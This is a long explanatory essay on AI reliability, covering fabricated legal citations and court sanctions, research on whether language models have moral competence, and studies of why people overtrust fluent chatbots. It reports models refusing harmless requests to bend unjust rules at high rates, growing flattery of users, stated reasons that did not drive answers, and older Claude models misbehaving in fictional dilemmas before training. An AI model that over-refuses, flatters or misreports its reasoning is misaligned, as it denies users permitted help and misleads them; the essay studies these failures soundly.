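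Professional duties place the responsibility on the person who uses the output. Rule 11 already did this in *Mata*, and some courts have added more specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a case exists is now easy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones, but it cannot check whether a real case supports the point. Most of the genuine cases in the *Mata* brief did not. Hicks also cites research in which the strongest models sometimes made mistakes that a lawyer has to know the case to notice, such as relying on decisions that other courts had set aside or conceding points that the client did not need to give up.

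Lawyers also need to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, from a 2025 article, for legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Those systems may have improved since.

### Whether sanctions work

Castel chose a penalty he thought sufficient to deter others. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 712 entries in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases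 & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. These counts leave out hallucinations that nobody caught.

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, puts the largest sum in an American case involving a lawyer at $110,204, though the median is $3,000. Both figures include opponents' legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. According to ABA Journal, some judges now also criticise lawyers who fail to report an opponent's fake citations. Even so, Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

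This increase doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers were also using AI much more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Without sanctions, there might have been even more fake citations. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so we can't tell.

The number of cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, according to Robert. Some of the latest drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mostly credits better models and tools, not sanctions. A Stanford study supports this explanation. Губайловский (Gubailovsky) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article, that the study found the newest models almost never invent references, though they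 flatter users more. If fear of punishment were the main cause, the decline should be steeper among lawyers, who can lose their licences, than among people representing themselves, but the quarterly totals do not separate the two groups.

Sanctions more plausibly affect what lawyers do after a mistake. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts that said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. That gives lawyers a reason to withdraw a false citation quickly, which is half of what the commitment account requires of a speaker. The prospect of leniency has no such effect on the model, whose citations improve only when developers improve it or connect it to better sources.

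Gaps in what ChatGPT had learnt and a tendency to guess explain well enough why it invented *Varghese*. The objection does not help explain the error, because a system that nobody can hold to its words could still get every citation right. If its premises hold, the objection does establish that a person or a company has to answer for the system's words when they are wrong.

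## Right moral answers for the right reasons

People also ask chatbots for moral advice. The philosopher Joshua May says in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Some researchers have concluded that models have moral expertise, but critics object that a model can give the right verdict without understanding why it is right.

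### Eleanor and the shopkeeper

The philosopher Alison Hills set out the distinction behind this objection, between knowing that something is wrong and understanding why, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but begins to suspect that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't work out whether eating eggs is wrong too.

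According to Hills, understanding why something is wrong consists of several abilities. Suppose reading Ann's diary was wrong because she had trusted you not to look. If you understand why it was wrong, you can follow that explanation, give it in your own words, and reach the verdict yourself from the facts. You can also do the same in similar cases. For example, you can see that reading the messages on Ann's phone would be wrong for the same reason, but fine if she had asked you to check them.

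Language models are better placed than Eleanor in one respect. They have trained on arguments about meat as well as verdicts, and they can explain a verdict at length. The dispute is over whether they can apply the reasons to new cases, and whether those reasons affect their verdicts at all. (The experiments with hints, described earlier, showed that a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that moved it.)

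Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why this second question matters. The shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because a good reputation brings in customers. Since he isn't motivated by fairness, he might start cheating if it became profitable.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, including May and several researchers at Google DeepMind, applied this distinction to language models in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They define moral performance as giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Most tests measure only performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgements.

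Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training text, which includes the standard test questions and what experts have written about them. They propose new questions designed to defeat guessing. One involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son. A model that relies on familiar patterns might condemn this as incest, although it involves no sex between relatives.

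Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend writing each case in many versions, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. A competent model's verdicts should respond only to the details that matter. Testers need both kinds of change, because a model that called everything wrong would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details. They also recommend asking the same question in different words and formats.

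The last obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so no single set of correct answers will fit them all. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats this as a problem with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and have no stable one of their own. Models' answers can also be too uniform. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models agreed with people on dilemmas where most people agreed, but failed to reflect the range of opinion where people were divided. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values brought their answers substantially closer to people's.

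May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks that future ones might be. His objection is behavioural, because the proposed tests could show that a model is competent. Others use "moral competence" in a more demanding sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that current models lack competence in that sense. No set of test cases could show that a model has it, so this version of the objection is one of principle.

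### Answering no to both questions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If you answer "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", you contradict yourself, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a bias towards this kind of contradiction in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

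The models also favoured inaction. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies behind these findings. In the first, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They were also more altruistic than people on nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second study compared logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, with 474 new participants, and the third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models again showed biases towards both inaction and "no". People often prefer inaction too, but less strongly, and they had no comparable bias towards "no".

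Researchers need both wordings to tell the two biases apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers "no" to "Should you leave?" 90% of the time and to "Should you stay?" 70% of the time. It chooses to stay 90% of the time on the first question but only 30% on the second. On average, it says "no" 80% of the time and chooses to stay 60% of the time. If researchers asked only the first question, the model would seem to favour staying 90% of the time.

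The bias towards "no" is also the more damaging of the two. A cautious adviser might have good reasons to recommend inaction, but nothing can justify contradictory answers to the same question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were also highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

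In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong biases towards "no" and inaction, but the pretrained version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier blames the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. That is plausible, because a rater who sees a single answer can't tell that the model would contradict it if the question were reversed.

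Developers have since replaced all these models. The form of a question still affects the moral judgements of newer ones, though the size of the effect varies between models.

### Finding what matters

In ordinary life, we have to work out which facts matter morally. Test cases often make this easier by leaving out background details and using words such as "steal" or "lie". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on 12 published cases of this kind, and then on 12 new ones that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help.

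Nearly 600 people in each experiment then chose between pairs of answers. The study reports the results as log-odds, β, with the answers of ordinary people at zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^−β) converts each β into the share of comparisons that a model should win against a person. The table lists these shares for the first task, identifying the relevant features.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
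|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at identifying the features that mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. All the models still did about as well as people at explaining why the features mattered and at drawing conclusions.

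The human answers set a high standard because each was the best of several for its case. This was true in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the decline. The new cases were noisier than the old ones, and the models could not have seen them in training, so the decline might reflect lost help from memory as well as difficulty in finding what matters. The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than ordinary people on any task. Either philosophical training didn't help with these cases, or the judges didn't recognise the difference it made.

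The same laboratory found no such weakness in newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 cases with and without distractions (irrelevant details, emotional stories and unrelated chats). The models listed the morally relevant features each time, and a program scored how similar in meaning the lists for the same case were. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

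This test had no human participants, and it measured stability, not correctness. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Andrew Shaw and colleagues in which emotional distractions shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The 2026 test took its emotional stories from Shaw's work. A model may therefore identify which facts matter while its verdict is still affected by something else, though confirming this would require running both tests on the same models.

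### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) examines how models reason from the facts of a moral dilemma to a verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. For half of the dilemmas, a language model then checked the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models from 2025 against the criteria.

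On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice and 53% of those for identifying relevant considerations. They did worst at weighing considerations against one another, where the average was 48% according to the results table but 41.5% according to the text. In a case about a school considering an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the possibility that pupils who relied on the tutor would think less for themselves and play worse in their next tournament. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics or programming.

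The experts' own answers also fell well short of full marks. Some experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning, about 500 words long, for 30 of the cases. Two sets of these answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Comparing them with the models' answers would be unfair because longer answers tend to meet more criteria, but the experts' scores show that a good answer can leave out much of what the criteria cover.

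Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 84% and 89% of the experts' points. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored between 68 and 72. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

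This is good evidence that the original scores understated models' ability at moral reasoning, but weaker evidence that models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' points. Since such a small model nearly matches the best ones on this task, the task probably measures how many familiar considerations a model can list. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results leave open whether models judge for the right reasons.

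### Teaching the reasons

If models don't grasp moral reasons, developers could try to teach them to. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits of its behaviour.

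The contrast fits Hills's distinction well. Practice on similar cases improved the models' verdicts on those cases, just as Eleanor's friend could improve her verdicts by answering more of her questions. Practice in advising other people carried over to situations where the model itself had to act, as one would expect if it had learnt something about the reasons. But stories about AIs behaving well helped too, and a story can present an admirable character without explaining why the character is right. The models may have learnt to act like a certain kind of assistant, which could improve their behaviour in many situations without giving them a better grasp of reasons.

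Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about this kind of training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier result could be an exception, but developers shouldn't assume that success on one test will carry over. The chatbot version of Llama is another reason for caution, since training meant to improve its answers seems to have given it biases that the pretrained version lacked.

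### A patient no test foresaw

One could reply that only reliable verdicts matter. People rely on calculators without asking whether they understand arithmetic, and a patient waiting for a transplant cares more about a fair decision than about how the system reached it.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 past decisions about who should receive a donated liver, and the model makes the right choice every time. If the cases were a random sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar decisions is below 0.1%, because a model with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Then someone invents an artificial liver that keeps some patients well for years. The sickest patients used to come first because they would die soonest, and a doctor who understands this can see that a patient with the device can wait. A model that has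 learnt only to put the patient with the worst liver first may keep her at the top of the list. The 3,000 correct decisions don't show whether the model would make this mistake, because none involved such a device.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* applies the same worry to AI agents, which will face far more kinds of situation than anyone can list in advance. Any rules that developers write will have gaps, so an agent has to work out what the reasons behind the rules require. A defender of the reply can accept this and say that the goal is still reliability, over a wider range of cases. That seems right as far as users are concerned. Someone who also cares whether an action deserves moral credit, as Kant did, will want more than reliability. But understanding doesn't guarantee good judgement, since thoughtful people disagree about new cases.

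Researchers can't test a model on situations nobody has thought of, but they can check whether its verdicts in known situations depend on the relevant reasons. Lazar describes an experiment with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali in which users asked for help getting around a rule. In some cases, the rule was unjust or absurd and breaking it would harm no one. In others, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both groups. Their refusals in the second group were correct, but the justification for the rule can't have produced them. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two groups better, so this is not a fault of language models in general. Lazar blames the way developers train the models.

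Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury also tested whether models' preferences stayed consistent as the stakes rose. If a model prefers one outcome to another, making the first outcome better shouldn't weaken that preference. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for consistency, and a model with only pretraining scored 10%. Preferences seemed more consistent on subjects close to the models' alignment training. Lazar's group hasn't yet tested whether distance from that training explains the difference. If it does, models will be least dependable in the unfamiliar situations where understanding matters most.

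Hills's account gave reason to expect that a system without moral understanding would let irrelevant details affect its verdicts, and the models of 2024 did. But a lack of understanding can't fully explain their bias towards answering "no", because the pretrained Llama did not have this bias, though it presumably understood morality no better than the chatbot version. The more demanding objection, that a model feels no concern for anyone, gives no reason to expect any of these errors.

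## The "stochastic parrots" paper and the harm of reading too much into fluent text

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice tend to read the answer as if someone meant it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that this habit makes language models harmful even when nobody intends to deceive. Before the paper was published, Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, left the company in a dispute over it. "Stochastic" means random, and critics now use the phrase "stochastic parrots" mostly to deny that models understand anything. But the paper's main argument is ethical, and the failure it describes involves both a system that produces fluent text and a person who reads intent into it.

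### A mistranslated greeting

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police took the output for what he had meant, and their mistake harmed him although he wasn't the one relying on the software. Bender, Gebru and colleagues worry that such errors will be harder to notice in longer passages, because fluent output lacks the clumsy wording that used to alert readers to a bad translation.

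"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts its explanation with how people understand one another. A listener works out what a speaker believes and wants, and readers do the same with strangers, forming a rough picture of whoever wrote an unsigned leaflet. They also picture an author for a model's text, though it has no author in the usual sense, and so they supply some of the coherence they find in it.

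Reading too much into fluent text can also harm people who never use a model. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For another training set, developers removed every page containing any of about 400 words, which excluded pornography and some hate speech but probably also pages by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text may write about women doctors as if they were exceptions. Its output will belittle some readers and confirm the prejudices of others, and developers may train later models on it. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with posts from invented sympathisers, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people.

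Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to collect no more training text than they could document. They also suggested that watermarks might make synthetic text detectable. They called work on imitating people "a bright line in ethical AI development" and said developers should not cross it without studying the likely effects.

### If the models do understand

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also claim, based on the octopus argument, that models have no access to meaning. If that claim is false, readers who find meaning in a model's text are not simply imagining it, and "parrot" is the wrong word. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is evidence against the paper's statement that no model of the world lies behind the text.

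Most of the ethical argument holds without this claim. If the translation software had understood Arabic and made a slip, as human translators do, the police would still have missed it and arrested the man. People who understand a language also repeat stereotypes in it. The argument requires only that readers assume something false about a text, such as that someone has checked it or will answer for it. A footnote in the paper comes close to this view, since it proposes to test for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation using it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. If an airline has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, customers are right to assume that someone will answer for what the chatbot tells them, whether or not it understands what it says.

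If models understood nothing but their text were always accurate and fair, readers who assumed the models understood it would be mistaken but seldom harmed. The ethical argument therefore depends on what people assume about chatbots and whether those assumptions lead them to accept errors, both of which researchers can measure.

### What people see in a chatbot

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It suggests that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a machine.

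In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. Average humanlikeness ratings were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

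The figure for consciousness is less alarming than it looks, because many participants may never have considered the question until they were asked to rate it in a survey. When they described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of its replies, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

### Seeming human and seeming right

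In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that making a chatbot seem more human did not make people trust it more on average, contrary to what critics usually assume. They gave some of the chatbots a name, a human emoji, a chattier style and a warmer manner. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on the five-point scale than the plainest one, and people wrote more to it. But in a game where people could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they entrusted practically the same amounts to both versions. Brazilians, however, reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one of the humanlike versions.

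*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this result. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, had more than 2,000 exchanges with versions of Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot seemed. Moving from the lowest to the highest warmth raised ratings of humanlikeness by 1.31 points out of 7 and trust by 0.60. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.31 points and had no significant effect on humanlikeness. Schimmelpfennig's humanlike chatbots seemed no more competent than the plain ones, so it makes sense that people did not trust them more.

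Trusting a more competent chatbot is reasonable, however, so to find misplaced trust, researchers have to see what people do when the chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 answered each one, and three of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, while others saw the same content in a neutral style. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot.

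People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, while others checked none. The answers included links to sources, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Participants who asked a second AI tended to be more accurate. Those who searched the web did not, possibly because Yazan and colleagues took their wrong options from misleading search results.

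Warmth therefore seems to cause harm on particular questions where people are unsure, and a general measure of trust can miss this. Fluency may work in a similar way. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes a halo effect, in which people notice one good quality in a chatbot, such as fluent writing, and assume it has others.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models got wrong, but had to write harder ones because newer models could answer most of them. When models make fewer errors, agreeing with every answer does less harm, but people who check the answers find few mistakes and may stop checking.

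### "I'm not sure, but…"

Confident wording can also mislead people who take it as a sign of accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that models answering in English have been less accurate when they used expressions of certainty.

Adding expressions of doubt to answers can help. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person or impersonal. The table gives the estimated percentages.

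| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no doubt expressed | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| "It's unclear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

First-person expressions of doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the answers and raised their accuracy. The improvement is surprising because the researchers attached doubt to both right and wrong answers, so it didn't indicate which ones to reject. Within the first-person group, people did about as well on the confident answers as on the doubtful ones. Seeing doubt expressed this way seems to have made them more careful in general.

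The impersonal version had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the first-person version, so the experiment doesn't show that "I" is the better choice. It also doesn't show that "I" makes a chatbot seem more human, since ratings of humanlikeness hardly changed. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites other studies in which "I" and emotional language made answers seem more credible and less risky, but also made people angrier when the system failed.

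The group without AI was as accurate as the group that saw first-person doubt. The warning removed most of the harm done by an unusually unreliable assistant, but people still did no better with the assistant than without it. The warning also made people less willing to use the system, with a score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no doubt, so a company that wants customers to return has a reason to leave such warnings out. Microsoft nevertheless recommends them in its guidance for designers, but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with real users.

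### Choosing words about models

Another remedy is to change how people talk about models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT sound like someone who intends to speak. In "Talking about large language models", the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urges people to keep reminding themselves how these systems work and to take care with words such as "knows" and "believes".

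In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects the public's views of it. Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on their views on five subjects, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. A separate group of 97 read warnings about catastrophe and did change their views, so the method could detect a shift.

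This was a single reading session, and Hou and colleagues accept that years of such language might have more effect. They also did not measure whether people relied on a chatbot's answers. Shanahan's advice may still help researchers think clearly, which is reason enough to follow it, but there is no evidence yet that it protects users.

Disclosure has not been shown to work either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all participants that they were talking to a chatbot, and most still rated it as humanlike. The study had no uninformed comparison group, so we can't tell whether the notice had any effect. Disclosure does prevent one kind of deception, and people have a right to know whether they are writing to a person.

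Of these remedies, expressing doubt has the best evidence for reducing misplaced trust, and a neutral style instead of a warm one also seems to help. But both experiments studied chatbot users who could check the answers. The man who wrote "good morning" could not add a warning to the translation. A notice that the translation was uncertain might have led the police to ask an Arabic speaker, but nobody has tested whether such notices protect people in his position.

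### Taking the parrot too literally

People can also underestimate models. Some of Yazan's participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Checking only took them time, but rejecting good advice can do more harm. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, an insignificant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, doctors and the AI assessed each case separately, and then the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Too little trust may partly explain the first result, though the doctors may also have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions.

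Lin treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as two versions of one misconception, which confuses competence at tasks with being an agent that has beliefs and experiences. Some people infer a mind from fluent writing, while others infer from the lack of a humanlike mind that a model can't do much. Keller and Eisenmann likewise object to ruling out machine cognition merely because the training objective is simple.

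The second mistake can make people careless about risk. Someone who thinks of a model as autocomplete may see no danger in connecting it to an email account or a company's servers, where its output can trigger actions. Lin argues that calling models mere parrots understates the risks from their unreliability, scale and misuse. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced "stochastic parrots" as a warning, and Lin says the trouble began when people detached the phrase from a much broader critique.

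Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform, and under what conditions. He therefore criticises the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, whose rules for authors state that models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking". An author can't learn from this whether to trust a model to check a reference. Lin's advice seems sound but, like Shanahan's, it still needs testing on the people who would have to follow it.

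The ethical argument predicted that people would accept false statements because of how they sounded, and the experiments with warmth and expressed doubt support this prediction. They give less support to the common assumption that people trust a chatbot more whenever it seems more human. The prediction does not depend on the claim that models lack meaning, since a fluent system that understood its own words could mislead people in the same way whenever it was wrong.
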